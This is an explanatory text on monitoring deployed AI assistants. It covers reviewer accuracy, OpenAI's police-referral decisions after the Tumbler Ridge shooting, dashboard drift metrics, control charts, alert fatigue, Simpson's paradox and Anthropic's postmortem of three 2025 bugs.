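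Two reviewers can agree and both be wrong, for instance because neither checked whether a payment had gone through. Low agreement between reviewers, measured by kappa, may come from a vague policy rather than careless reading. It helps to record separately what happened in the session, which rule it broke and what the company should do, because two reviewers may agree that a user described shooting people but disagree about whether to call the police.

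### From ten failures to three

The losses at each stage multiply. The company's weaker classifier flags 90% of the 10 daily failures, and reviewers read half of the flagged sessions. Assume that they recognise 70% of the failures they read. The 70% is an assumption, chosen to match the 30% of rare targets that people missed in the laboratory and in the mammography study. The number of failures that reviewers recognise each day is then

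10 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 3.15

Of the 10 failures, 1 never enters the queue, 4.5 expire there unreviewed, and reviewers close about 1.4 as harmless. Over a year, the company finds about 1,150 failures and misses about 2,500.

A second reading of every case would catch more of the failures in the cases read, but it would double the reading time. If the first reader recognises 70% of failures and the second recognises 70% of those the first missed, together they recognise 91%. An overloaded team that can read only half its flags with one reading each would read only a quarter with two.

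| | Flagged | Read | Recognised | Failures found per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker classifier, one reading | 90% | 50% | 70% | 3.2 |
| Weaker classifier, two readings | 90% | 25% | 91% | 2.0 |
| Weaker classifier, twice the reviewers, one reading | 90% | 100% | 70% | 6.3 |
| Better classifier, one reading | 90% | 100% | 70% | 6.3 |
| Better classifier, two readings | 90% | 100% | 91% | 8.2 |

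With the weaker classifier, double reading cuts the failures found from about three a day to two. With the better one, it raises the number from six to eight, and the company still needs fewer than half of its reviewers. In the table, the two readers' mistakes are independent. In practice, the readers would tend to miss the same difficult cases, so the gain would be smaller.

A second opinion takes less reviewer time if it is limited to the cases that the first reviewer wants to escalate. Suppose reviewers wrongly escalate 1% of the harmless sessions they read. With the weaker classifier, they would pass on about 50 harmless cases a day along with 3 real failures. If a second reviewer applied the same standards independently, the two would escalate only about one harmless case every two days, but they would also miss about one of the 3 failures each day. Missing that failure might be acceptable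 if escalation means a visit from the police, but not if it means looking up a payment.

### Tumbler Ridge

The estimate counts a failure as found once a reviewer recognises it, but the company may still decide not to act or choose the wrong action. OpenAI had to decide what to do about a user who later carried out a mass shooting. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five children and an education assistant at her former school before killing herself.

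In June 2025, about eight months earlier, she had described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, summarising the Wall Street Journal's account, reports that about a dozen OpenAI employees discussed her messages and some urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police. OpenAI suspended the account but did not tell the police, because it concluded that her activity did not meet its threshold of a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

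OpenAI has confirmed the main steps. Its vice president of global policy wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had detected the account, and that human reviewers had then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her to the police. The reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent planning" (O’Leary, 2026).

Accounts differ on who made the decision. WXXI News' *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) describes 30 complaints by people who were at the school. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat against real people and recommended alerting the police. They say Chris Lehane's global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the original decision, and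 denied that public relations played any part.

British Columbia has also sued OpenAI. According to Bot Mutiny's *B.C. Sues OpenAI Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), the province alleges that chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders overruled the safety staff, and cites whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. These remain allegations, but OpenAI and its critics agree that the account was flagged and that people reviewed it.

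The word "imminent" probably mattered a great deal. A reviewer in June 2025 could have found the threat credible and still judged, correctly, that no attack was about to happen. A rule that requires a threat to be both credible and imminent excludes a dangerous person whose attack is months away.

Suspending the account also ended the conversation where a later, more urgent threat might have appeared. Van Rootselaar opened a second account. OpenAI had a system for detecting banned users who return, but O'Leary acknowledged that the company found this account only after Van Rootselaar's name became public. A company that bans someone without telling the police therefore needs a reliable way to notice if that person returns.

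Nobody can know whether a report about the chats would have prevented the attack. Police had already answered mental-health calls at the home and had once seized guns there, which they later returned to their lawful owner. A report might or might not have led them to take the risk more seriously.

### How OpenAI changed its rules

In her letter of 26 February 2026, O'Leary said that OpenAI had begun revising its referral criteria several months earlier. Under the new criteria, OpenAI can identify a risk of imminent violence even if the user does not discuss a target, a means and a time. Mental-health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the account from June 2025 if it discovered that account today. She also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks of the thresholds at which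 software flags violent content.

Global News asked exactly when the new criteria had taken effect, after OpenAI had not answered similar questions. The date matters because new criteria normally apply only to new cases. If OpenAI loosened its criteria before the attack, rechecking old cases might have brought this account back to a reviewer. The minister, Evan Solomon, later said OpenAI would recheck previously flagged cases under its new standards. OpenAI did not specifically confirm this, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*.

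On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports an earlier rate of about 15 to 30 a year. At 200 a quarter, OpenAI would make about 800 a year, roughly 27 to 53 times as many. The comparison is rough because the older figure comes from unnamed sources and the two counts may not cover the same kinds of case.

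The number of referrals is a poor measure of their quality. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) points out that OpenAI did not break the figure down by result or location, compare it with earlier quarters or give outsiders a way to verify it. The total would be the same whether the police had found 150 serious plots or 5. It also excludes any dangerous users OpenAI reviewed but did not refer.

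OpenAI linked to two news reports as evidence that referrals disrupt violent plots. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes one of them, about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. The authorities held the man for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching his son. Those dates put his arrest around 20 June, so this referral cannot be one of the more than 200 made in the third quarter.

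The farmer denies guilt, and his lawyer argues that OpenAI gave investigators the farmer's messages but not ChatGPT's replies. Without the replies, a reader may be unable to tell whether a user was making plans, playing a role or responding to the chatbot's suggestions.

Another referral ended in a criminal sentence. bzh.life's *Потенційний вбивця викрив себе у розмовах із ChatGPT про власну колишню дівчину*, a Ukrainian news item that relies on the German newspaper Bild, reports that a 25-year-old man described to ChatGPT his plans to kidnap, rape and kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI's software flagged the messages, an employee read them, and the company told the FBI. A court gave him eight years' probation and banned him from contacting the woman or owning firearms.

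OpenAI reports child sexual abuse far more often than it refers violence to police. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day, compared with about two police referrals a day for violence. US law requires companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know of it, whereas OpenAI largely decides for itself when to refer violent conversations to police.

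OpenAI also announced in October that it would let software do more before a person reads anything. According to CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push*, ChatGPT will be able to end chats in which a user appears fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause an account after several such chats. ChatGPT will also answer more cautiously when recent chats contain warning signs. These steps don't have to wait in the review queue, but they may also affect novelists or frightened teenagers, and OpenAI has not published an error rate. It plans to release its first Community Safety Report, covering the second half of 2026, in early 2027.

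### How low the bar for telling the police should be

Before the shooting, OpenAI's staff disagreed about when to notify the police. According to Mint, employees from several departments met to review about 10 cases and settle the criteria for referrals. Investigators wanted to notify the police far more often. The legal team argued for more privacy, and the company was concerned about the distress that unannounced police visits cause young people and their families.

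OpenAI employees considered two similar cases that the company treated differently. OpenAI had told the police about a high-school student in Tennessee who appeared to be planning a school shooting. It did not report a teenager in Texas who role-played a school shooting with ChatGPT for hours and uploaded a map of his school and pictures of himself with a gun. As far as employees know, he has not hurt anyone. That does not settle whether the decision was right, because even very dangerous behavior may lead to violence only occasionally.

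One argument for a lower bar is that the police can find out things the company cannot. A reviewer at OpenAI sees only the chat and may have no way to tell whether the user has a gun or has threatened a classmate, but the police can often check both. If reviewers must wait for clear evidence of imminent violence in the chat, they have to settle a question that the police are better placed to answer. A missed attack can also kill many people, which is far worse than the upset caused by an unnecessary visit.

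The case against a loose bar for referrals starts with the fact that attackers are rare. As an invented example, suppose 10,000 accounts a year reach OpenAI's deeper investigation, and 20 of them belong to people who will attack someone. The company refers 100 accounts under a strict bar, including 8 of the 20, and 2,000 under a loose bar, including 16. The loose bar identifies 8 more attackers but adds 1,892 referrals of people who would not have attacked anyone, or about 237 for each additional attacker.

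Whether that tradeoff is acceptable depends on what the police do with a referral. Checking whether someone owns a gun intrudes much less than sending armed officers to the door or, as in the Brazilian case, holding someone for 54 days. Some referrals of people who would never have attacked anyone may also be worthwhile, because a threat can itself be a crime or a sign that somebody needs help.

Reporting users to the police also raises privacy concerns. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Geist (2026) accepts that a report would have been better in hindsight, but argues that OpenAI should be judged on whether it had a sound process and followed it. He warns that a duty to report suspicious conversations would encourage companies to watch their users more closely. The same duty would presumably extend to almost everything people write, including e-mails, text messages and stored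 documents. Users who fear a police visit might also stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts, and it then couldn't calm them or direct them to help.

This objection is stronger against a general duty to search for suspicious users than against reporting the Tumbler Ridge account. OpenAI's software had already scanned those conversations and its staff had read them, which was much of the intrusion. A report would have added the risk of harm from a police response, and the company could have weighed that risk against the content of the messages.

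Geist proposes that companies disclose the standards they use for escalation and publish how many reports they make to the authorities each year. He suggests that the government develop uniform standards if the public finds the companies' standards too strict. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet-policy clinic, argues that restricting access to chatbots would not settle what companies must do when they detect alarming behavior. It notes that Solomon and Altman reportedly discussed having Canadian experts assess flagged conversations and decide whether to notify the police.

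Letting outside experts decide whether to refer a user to the police would take that decision away from a company with its own reputation to protect, but it would add a step that could delay urgent cases. Yearly totals would be more useful if the police reported back on which referrals had been well founded. OpenAI could then estimate the precision of its referrals and adjust its threshold, though it still would not know how many dangerous users it had failed to refer.

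## How dashboards turn logs into metrics and alarms

Dashboard software condenses the day's million sessions into a few numbers and compares them with their normal values. If the difference is large enough, the software alerts an engineer, who looks for the cause. The table follows this process for the company in the running example. The delays are invented, but plausible for a chart that covers one day at a time.

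| Step | Choice | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Record events | Which fields to keep | Minutes |
| Attach labels or scores | Classifier, user rating or later outcome | Minutes for a classifier, weeks for an outcome |
| Group by time window | Hour, day or week | Up to the length of the window |
| Compute a metric | Count, share or average | Minutes |
| Compare with a baseline | Last week, last month or a fixed period | None, once enough history exists |
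| Raise an alarm | How large a difference counts | Minutes, or until someone opens the dashboard |
| Investigate | Which sessions and recent changes to examine | Hours to days |

A failure at 10 a.m. on Monday is included in a count that closes at midnight. If an engineer first sees the alarm at 9 a.m. on Tuesday, no one starts looking for the cause until 23 hours after the failure.

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 sources on how organisations carry out this process. In those sources, software does most of the detecting and alerting, while people still do much of the work of choosing what to measure and investigating what went wrong.

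### Choices that shape the chart

The company has to decide what to record before it needs the data. It can count false payment confirmations only if the log includes both the assistant's replies and its calls to the bank's payment system. If it starts logging those calls in June, it can't count May's false confirmations.

Missing records can also look like an improvement on a chart. Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024) interviewed 18 machine-learning engineers for *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, and one described data that covered only 40 of the 50 states it should have. If the assistant's mobile app stopped sending logs, the number of flagged sessions would fall even if the assistant's behavior had not changed. A second chart, of total sessions, would show the gap.

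A count also rises and falls with traffic. The company's weaker classifier flags about 1% of sessions, or 10,000 on a normal day. If traffic grows by 10%, the classifier flags 11,000, even if the assistant works as well as before. The share flagged stays at 1%, so it is the safer metric when traffic varies.

The baseline raises a similar problem, because usage on a Sunday may be very different from usage on a Monday. Comparing each day with the same weekday in earlier weeks helps. But a baseline that moves forward in time gradually includes the data from any failure that nobody fixes, and after a few months the failure looks normal on the chart. A fixed baseline avoids this but slowly goes out of date. Naveed and colleagues recommend checking that past data still match the current model and conditions before using them to set a threshold.

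### Ground truth and proxy metrics

The longest delay often comes from waiting for ground truth, such as a customer's complaint about a late fee three weeks after the session. Sometimes the company never learns the truth, and its own response can be the reason. For example, a bank that blocks a suspicious payment may never find out whether the payment was fraudulent.

Late labels also distort charts. Suppose customers eventually report 6 of each day's 10 failures, usually after about three weeks. A chart of confirmed failures by session date would show 6 a day for the month before last and almost none for this week. The line would always fall towards the right-hand edge, which a manager could mistake for progress. To compare the two periods fairly, the company would have to count only reports that arrived within the same number of days after each session.

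Most dashboards therefore rely on proxy metrics, which are available immediately. Common ones include response times, error rates, user ratings and the scores that a language model gives to an assistant's answers. Hardware measurements are weak indicators of quality. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) point out in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* that a model's performance can decline while processor and memory use remain normal.

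Some failures leave nearly every proxy unchanged. Suppose the bank moves its cutoff for same-day payments from 5 p.m. to 3 p.m. Customers still ask the same question and the assistant still gives the same answer, which is now wrong. This is concept drift, a change in the relation between inputs and correct outputs. Only two of the 94 sources in the review by Naveed and colleagues monitor it, probably because doing so requires knowing the correct outputs.

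A proxy is more useful when the company knows how accurate it is. The company could have people check a random sample of flagged and unflagged sessions each week and compare their verdicts with the proxy. It would need to repeat the comparison after model updates, since a new model might write more convincing wrong answers and get better ratings for them.

### Measuring drift

It is much easier to detect a change in inputs or outputs than a change in their correctness. A widely used measure is the population stability index (PSI), familiar from credit scoring. The company sorts sessions into bins and compares each bin's share now, p, with its share in the baseline, q:

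PSI = sum over all bins of (p − q) × ln(p / q)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Both factors are positive when a bin grows and negative when it shrinks, so every change adds to the total. Suppose the company sorts sessions by length.

| Session length | Baseline share (q) | Current share (p) | p − q | ln(p / q) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 50% | 40% | −0.10 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
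| Medium | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long | 20% | 30% | 0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | | 0.063 |

Both shares moved by ten percentage points, but long sessions contribute almost twice as much as short ones because their share changed more relative to its starting value.

By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.10 means little change, 0.10 to 0.25 means moderate change, and anything higher means significant change. The company would therefore do nothing about a PSI of 0.063, even though an extra 100,000 sessions a day are now long. The cutoffs are conventions and vary between sources. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) attributes a version with an upper cutoff of 0.25 to Lewis, while *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, uses 0.2.

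Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, explains why no fixed cutoff can suit every chart. Even when nothing has changed, two samples differ by chance, and they differ more when they are small or have many bins. Building on work by Yurdakul and Naranjo, Ba uses a rule that takes both into account. If the baseline contains n sessions and the current sample m, and nothing has changed, then

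n × m / (n + m) × PSI

approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, a standard curve in statistics, with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of bins. With three bins, this quantity exceeds 5.99 only 5% of the time by chance.

For two samples of 100 sessions, the formula gives a cutoff of about 0.12. The conventional cutoff of 0.10 would raise a false alarm about 8% of the time with three bins and about 83% with ten. For two samples of a million sessions, the calculated cutoff is 0.000012, so a shift of 0.2% of sessions from short to long would exceed it.

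The rule is most useful for small samples. With a million sessions a day, almost any difference is statistically significant, so the company has to decide how large a change matters. Naveed and colleagues list among the field's open problems that drift tests are too sensitive at production scale.

PSI also fails when a bin is empty in one of the samples, because the formula then divides by zero or takes the logarithm of zero. Some companies set that bin's contribution to zero or merge the bin with another. Either fix could hide a new kind of session, which a drift chart should reveal. Ba recommends a related measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which still works with empty bins.

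Even a correctly calibrated PSI doesn't measure whether a change is harmful. Sessions might have become longer because customers are bringing harder problems, or because customers have to repeat themselves when the assistant misunderstands them. To find out which, somebody has to read some of the long sessions.

### The control chart

A control chart shows whether today's figure is unusual compared with ordinary variation. Walter Shewhart developed it in the 1920s to monitor manufacturing. The chart plots one number per period, with a centre line at the usual average and limits three standard deviations above and below it. The standard deviation measures how far the number typically is from the average.

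If sessions are independent, the standard deviation of the number flagged is

√(N × p × (1 − p))

where N is the number of sessions and p the share that the classifier normally flags. With N = 1,000,000 and p = 0.01, it is about 100. The company's limits are therefore about 9,700 and 10,300. By chance alone, the count would go above the upper limit on about one day in 740, or once every two years.

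Now suppose a bad release makes 1 session in 1,000 fail, raising failures from 10 a day to 1,000. The classifier catches 90% of them, so it flags 900 failures and about 9,990 harmless sessions. The total, about 10,900, is nine standard deviations above normal. If the release went out at midnight and the chart updates during the day, the count passes 10,300 at about 10:40 p.m. that day.

Dashboards are very good at detecting a sudden rise in failures like this one. The chart shows the rise without anyone reading the sessions, even though more than nine-tenths of the flags are still false alarms. Reviewers would also notice the bad release, because real failures would go from fewer than 1 in 1,000 flagged sessions to about 1 in 12. But if they worked through a month-long backlog in order of arrival, they would not open the first of those sessions for another month. The 10 failures on a normal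 day add only 9 flags, far too few to move the chart.

A shorter window can give an earlier warning but contains less evidence. The table assumes steady traffic and counts only false alarms at the upper limit.

| Window | Normal count | Upper limit | Count after bad release | Chance of an alarm in one window | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 417 | 478 | 454 | 13% | About one a month |
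| 6 hours | 2,500 | 2,649 | 2,722 | 92% | About two a year |
| 1 day | 10,000 | 10,300 | 10,890 | Almost 100% | About one every two years |

Six consecutive hourly checks have only about a 57% chance of catching the release, compared with 92% for a single check of the same six hours. Each hourly check leaves out the slightly high counts from earlier hours, which charts with cumulative alarms include. For a much worse failure, such as an outage, the hourly chart would be better.

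The company can also chart each release separately. Many of the engineers Shankar and colleagues interviewed deploy changes in stages to a growing share of users. If the bad release first went to 10% of users, it would add about 90 flags a day, too few to notice in the company-wide total. Among those users, daily flags would rise from 1,000 to about 1,089, just under a limit of 1,094. That release's chart would have a 43% chance of raising an alarm on the first day, and only 100 sessions a day would fail until it did.

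These calculations depend on sessions being independent, but real sessions often aren't. If flagged sessions came in groups of four from the same users, the standard deviation would double to about 200. The upper limit would rise to 10,600, and the chart would still catch the bad release. But if holidays, news and marketing campaigns raised the standard deviation to 400, the limit would be 11,200 and the release would probably go unnoticed. The company should measure the variation over many past days instead of relying on the formula.

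### From an alarm to a cause

When an alarm goes off at 10,900 flags, the engineer knows that something has changed, but not what. The engineer can start by splitting the count by model version, language and type of request, and then read some flagged sessions from whichever group has grown. About 8% of all flags are now real failures, so 50 flagged sessions chosen at random would contain about four.

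A false confirmation could come from the model, the software that calls the bank's payment system or the payment system itself, and each may have its own charts. None of the sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed covers monitoring at every layer of a system, from incoming data to business results. The most commonly reported challenge, mentioned in 31 sources, was tracing a fault to its origin.

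Finding and fixing a problem often takes days. Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, surveyed 91 people who work with machine learning systems. 16% said finding and fixing a problem took less than a day, 44% said one to two days, and about 40% said three days or more. The bad release would cause about 2,000 failures in two days and 7,000 in a week. The company could prevent many of them by restoring the previous version before it understood the cause.

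### Alert fatigue

One control chart rarely raises a false alarm, but companies have many charts. With 100 independent charts, each with an upper and a lower limit, at least one would raise a false alarm on about 24% of days. Engineers who keep checking alarms and finding nothing may start to ignore them or switch them off, which is known as alert fatigue.

Engineers interviewed by Shankar and colleagues often set alerts on every input and prediction, and one said that "no one knows how to set" the thresholds. When engineers leave, their successors struggle to interpret the thresholds they chose. One interviewee estimated that 90% of alerts needed no immediate action and could remember only one, years earlier, that had required getting up in the middle of the night. At another company, false alarms overwhelmed new engineers on their first on-call shifts, so new engineers began by shadowing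 a colleague.

Experienced engineers preferred to look through the alerts themselves rather than silence them, because they could learn something about the system even from false alarms. Reading alerts this way takes time to learn, and it probably stops working when there are too many to look at.

It isn't clear how common alert fatigue is, since the interviews covered only 18 people. Respondents to the 2025 survey by Naveed and colleagues also complained of false alarms, but only 34% of participants answered the question about challenges. The researchers recruited most participants through social media and direct messages, and two-thirds worked in teams of ten or fewer, so the answers may not represent larger companies.

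Computer security and cloud services have the same problem on a larger scale. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes how security analysts cope with a constant stream of weak alerts by suppressing whole categories, skimming by severity and relying too heavily on the scores their tools assign. A skilled attacker can exploit the resulting blind spots.

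*AlertGuardian* (2026) reports on a gaming platform where more than 10,000 rules produced about 300,000 alerts a day. Software that filtered out noise cut the number by 95%, to about ten a minute. Another program then classified each minute by whether an engineer needed to act, and was right 98% of the time. At that rate it could make up to 29 wrong decisions a day, and the accuracy figure doesn't show whether they were missed incidents or unnecessary calls to engineers.

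Wider limits are a simpler remedy. At four standard deviations, 100 charts would together raise a false alarm only about twice a year, and the bad release would still trigger an alarm on the chart of flagged sessions, whose limit would be 10,400. But the company would miss some smaller failures, and wider limits would prevent few of the alarms that have a real but harmless cause, such as a public holiday.

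Ba suggests the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure for monitoring many measurements at once. The company calculates a p-value for each chart, the probability of a result at least as extreme if nothing had changed, and ranks the charts from smallest p-value to largest. With 100 charts and a target of 5%, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05%, the next with 0.10%, and so on. It finds the last chart whose p-value is below its cutoff and raises alarms for that chart and every chart ranked before it. If the charts are independent, the share of a day's alarms that are false averages no more than 5%, and at least one false alarm occurs on about 5% of the days when nothing has changed, instead of 24%.

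One interviewee told Shankar and colleagues about a model that decides whether to show an alert based on how often engineers have acted on alerts of that type. Such a filter could remove a lot of noise, but if tired engineers have been ignoring a useful type of alert, the model will learn to hide it.

### Evidence from live systems

The calculations above show what a control chart should catch if its assumptions hold. There is much less published evidence on how well monitoring tools work in practice. Of the 94 sources in the 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues, 78 present a monitoring approach or tool. The review sorts them by how they were evaluated:

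| Evaluation | Sources | Share of the 78 |
|---|---|---|
| No formal evaluation | 45 | 58% |
| Offline or controlled evaluation | 24 | 31% |
| Evaluation in live production | 9 | 12% |

These figures describe what organisations have published, not how many tools work. Of the 94 sources, 39 are tool websites, which rarely report formal tests, and a company may have tested its product privately. The review also left out approaches with no evidence of real-world use, including some laboratory research. Still, a company choosing a tool usually can't look up how many failures the tool misses, how often it raises false alarms or how quickly it detects a problem in a live system. Nirujan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a review of 44 studies. Many of those studies proposed designs or prototypes, but fewer tested them in realistic production settings.

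The evidence is weakest for generative AI, which includes chatbots and agents. Of the 50 sources Naveed and colleagues found on it, 46 had not been academically published, and 33 were websites for tools. One vendor claims that more than 4,000 teams use its product, and another claims to have monitored over 10 billion model outputs. These figures show that the products are popular and can handle heavy traffic, but they don't measure what share of failures the tools catch.

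Language models that grade other models' answers are a particular concern because dashboards often chart their scores. Little is known about how well these scores match expert judgment in different fields, or whether they still match when the model changes. A dashboard built on the judge that missed all 23 defects in Zhang and colleagues' coffee-ordering study would have shown none of them.

A company can test its dashboard by deliberately introducing faults, which Naveed and colleagues recommend as a way to evaluate how well monitoring traces a problem to its source. For example, it could copy an old day's log, insert 1,000 false payment confirmations, and check whether an alarm goes off and how long an engineer takes to find the cause. This would test the whole process, from the log to the investigation, but only for failures that somebody thought to insert.

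## What averages and totals hide

A dashboard can count every failure without revealing any of them, because each number on a chart combines the failures with everything else that happened in the same period. How much this hides depends on how rare the failure is, whether the mix of sessions is changing, and whether the chart counts requests or people.

### Failures too rare to move the count

In the running example, the 10 daily failures add 9 flags to the weaker classifier's daily count, which varies by about 100 by chance. Averaging over many days reduces the noise, because high days and low days partly cancel. The standard deviation of an average over T days is 100/√T, so the 9 flags amount to three standard deviations when

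9 = 3 × 100/√T

This gives a T of about 1,100 days, or three years. Statisticians call this kind of loss dilution.

Even three years is optimistic, because the calculation assumes that the company knows exactly how many flags it would get without the failures. If it has to estimate that number from an earlier period of the same length, both averages are noisy and each period has to last about 2,200 days. If the failures began at launch, no earlier period is free of them, and the chart's normal level already includes them.

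The chart does little better if the failure becomes ten times as common. At 100 failures a day, the count rises by about 81 flags and has roughly a 1.4% chance of crossing the upper control limit on any one day. The company would wait 70 days on average for an alarm, and about 7,000 sessions would fail in the meantime.

Average scores have the same weakness. Suppose customers rate every session from 1 to 5, the average is 4.5, and all 10 failed sessions get a 1. Preventing all 10 failures would raise the day's average by only 0.000035. Engineers often chart a percentile instead, such as the response time that 99% of sessions stay below, because an average can hide a slow minority. But the slowest 1% of the company's traffic is 10,000 sessions, so 10 of those could take an hour each without moving the 99th percentile.

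A count also ignores how serious each failure is. Dangerous medical advice and a rude reply each add one flag.

### When the mix of sessions changes

Suppose the company also charts ordinary wrong answers, which are far more common than the serious failure. Over a few months, the assistant gets worse in every language, yet its overall error rate falls.

| | Share of sessions before | Error rate before | Share of sessions after | Error rate after |
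|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 80% | 2% | 95% | 2.5% |
| Other languages | 20% | 10% | 5% | 12% |
| All sessions | 100% | 3.6% | 100% | About 3.0% |

The overall rate is an average weighted by traffic, and a larger share of traffic is now in English, where errors are rarer. This reversal is known as Simpson's paradox, after the statistician Edward Simpson, who wrote about it in 1951. *When Numbers Mislead Us* (2025) points out that it is counterintuitive but involves no logical contradiction.

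The best-known real example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973. *Explaining the "Why"* (2026), which proposes a method for dividing a change in a total among its causes, gives overall admission rates of 30.35% for women and 44.52% for men. Most departments in that dataset admitted women at a rate similar to or higher than the rate for men, but women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants.

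A total can also move when no group has changed. If the error rates had stayed at 2% and 10%, the same shift towards English would have lowered the overall rate from 3.6% to 2.4%. *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (2025) describes this variant as Yule's association paradox, in which a relationship appears in the total but in none of the groups. A shift in the other direction can cause a false alarm. A marketing campaign abroad would raise the company's error rate even if the answers in each language were as good as before.

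The company can correct for the mix by applying the new error rates to the old shares of traffic. That gives 0.8 × 2.5% + 0.2 × 12%, or 4.4%. Worse answers therefore raised the overall rate by 0.8 percentage points, and the shift towards English lowered it by 1.4.

The uncorrected figure is still true. Out of a million sessions a day, the number with errors fell from 36,000 to 29,750, and a manager deciding how many people to hire to fix errors needs that number. But it isn't evidence that the assistant improved. The manager should also ask why the mix of languages changed. If total traffic stayed the same, sessions in other languages fell from 200,000 a day to 50,000. Perhaps those customers, who got the worst service, left because a tenth of their answers were wrong. Their leaving would then have lowered the overall error rate.

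*Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) tested whether training a language model to be fairer in one respect made it less fair in others. The results showed no such side effect when averaged over all contexts, but in ambiguous contexts fairness declined significantly for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability.

User ratings can also hide changes because the people giving them change their standards. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and can vote that both are bad. Across the whole site, "both are bad" made up 19.4% of votes in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. A manager looking at these figures would conclude that little had changed.

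The models had improved a great deal. Chen and colleagues estimate that a typical model from the end of the period would score about 78% against one from the beginning. But voters had also become harsher. Among pairs of models whose versions never changed, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The two trends roughly cancelled in the total. Individual voters became harsher over time, so a change in who was voting can't explain all of the increase.

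Chen and colleagues attribute the rise to voters' standards after testing other explanations, such as harder questions and changes to the website. They could not rule these out completely because the log omits the text of questions and answers. Their remedy still looks practical. They used votes on unchanged models to estimate how much harsher voters became each month, then subtracted that from the votes on other models. This cut the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A company could do something similar by keeping an old version of its assistant running for a small random share of users.

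### Requests, users and Anthropic's three bugs

Before charting an error rate, the company has to decide what to count. If a fault affects a share p of requests at random, and a user makes k requests, the chance that the user meets the fault at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a fault has an independent 1% chance of affecting each request, and each user makes 30 requests a month. About 26% of users would encounter the fault in a given month, and for most of them it would be an occasional annoyance. If the fault instead follows particular accounts, it might affect every request from 1% of users, making the product useless to them, and none from the rest. A chart of the percentage of requests affected would show 1% in both cases.

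Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes an incident that showed both patterns. On 5 August 2025, a routing error began sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4, one of the company's language models, to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic among its servers made the error more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of the model's requests.

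About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of going to the wrong type, a user would reach a 30% chance of at least one error after 44 requests. The actual errors were less evenly spread because the routing was "sticky", so a wrong server that had answered a user once was likely to answer the follow-up messages too. Some users therefore had a long run of poor answers while others noticed nothing.

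A routing error that affects 0.8% of answers is hard to see in user ratings. In an invented example, 10,000 people a day rate an answer, and they give a thumbs-down to 10% of normal answers and 20% of misrouted ones. Misrouting 0.8% of answers raises the overall thumbs-down share from 10% to 10.08%, while chance alone moves it by about 0.3 percentage points from day to day. If 16% of answers were misrouted all day, the share would be 11.6%, and the problem would be obvious.

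Anthropic introduced two more bugs on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or obvious errors into computer code. The other could make the software discard a model's most probable next word. The three bugs affected different models at different rates, and only the routing error reached customers who used Claude through Amazon or Google. Together they looked like random, inconsistent degradation, and no single cause explained all the complaints.

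Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic found it hard to distinguish those complaints from the normal variation in feedback. It began investigating only in late August, after the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. When complaints spiked on 29 August, the company did not immediately connect the spike to that day's traffic change. It deployed a fix for the routing error on 4 September, 30 days after the error began.

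Anthropic's evaluations did not capture the problem users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A coding agent may notice and repair a faulty line it wrote, so the final result still passes the test even though the user sees a slower and more erratic agent. Anthropic also admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

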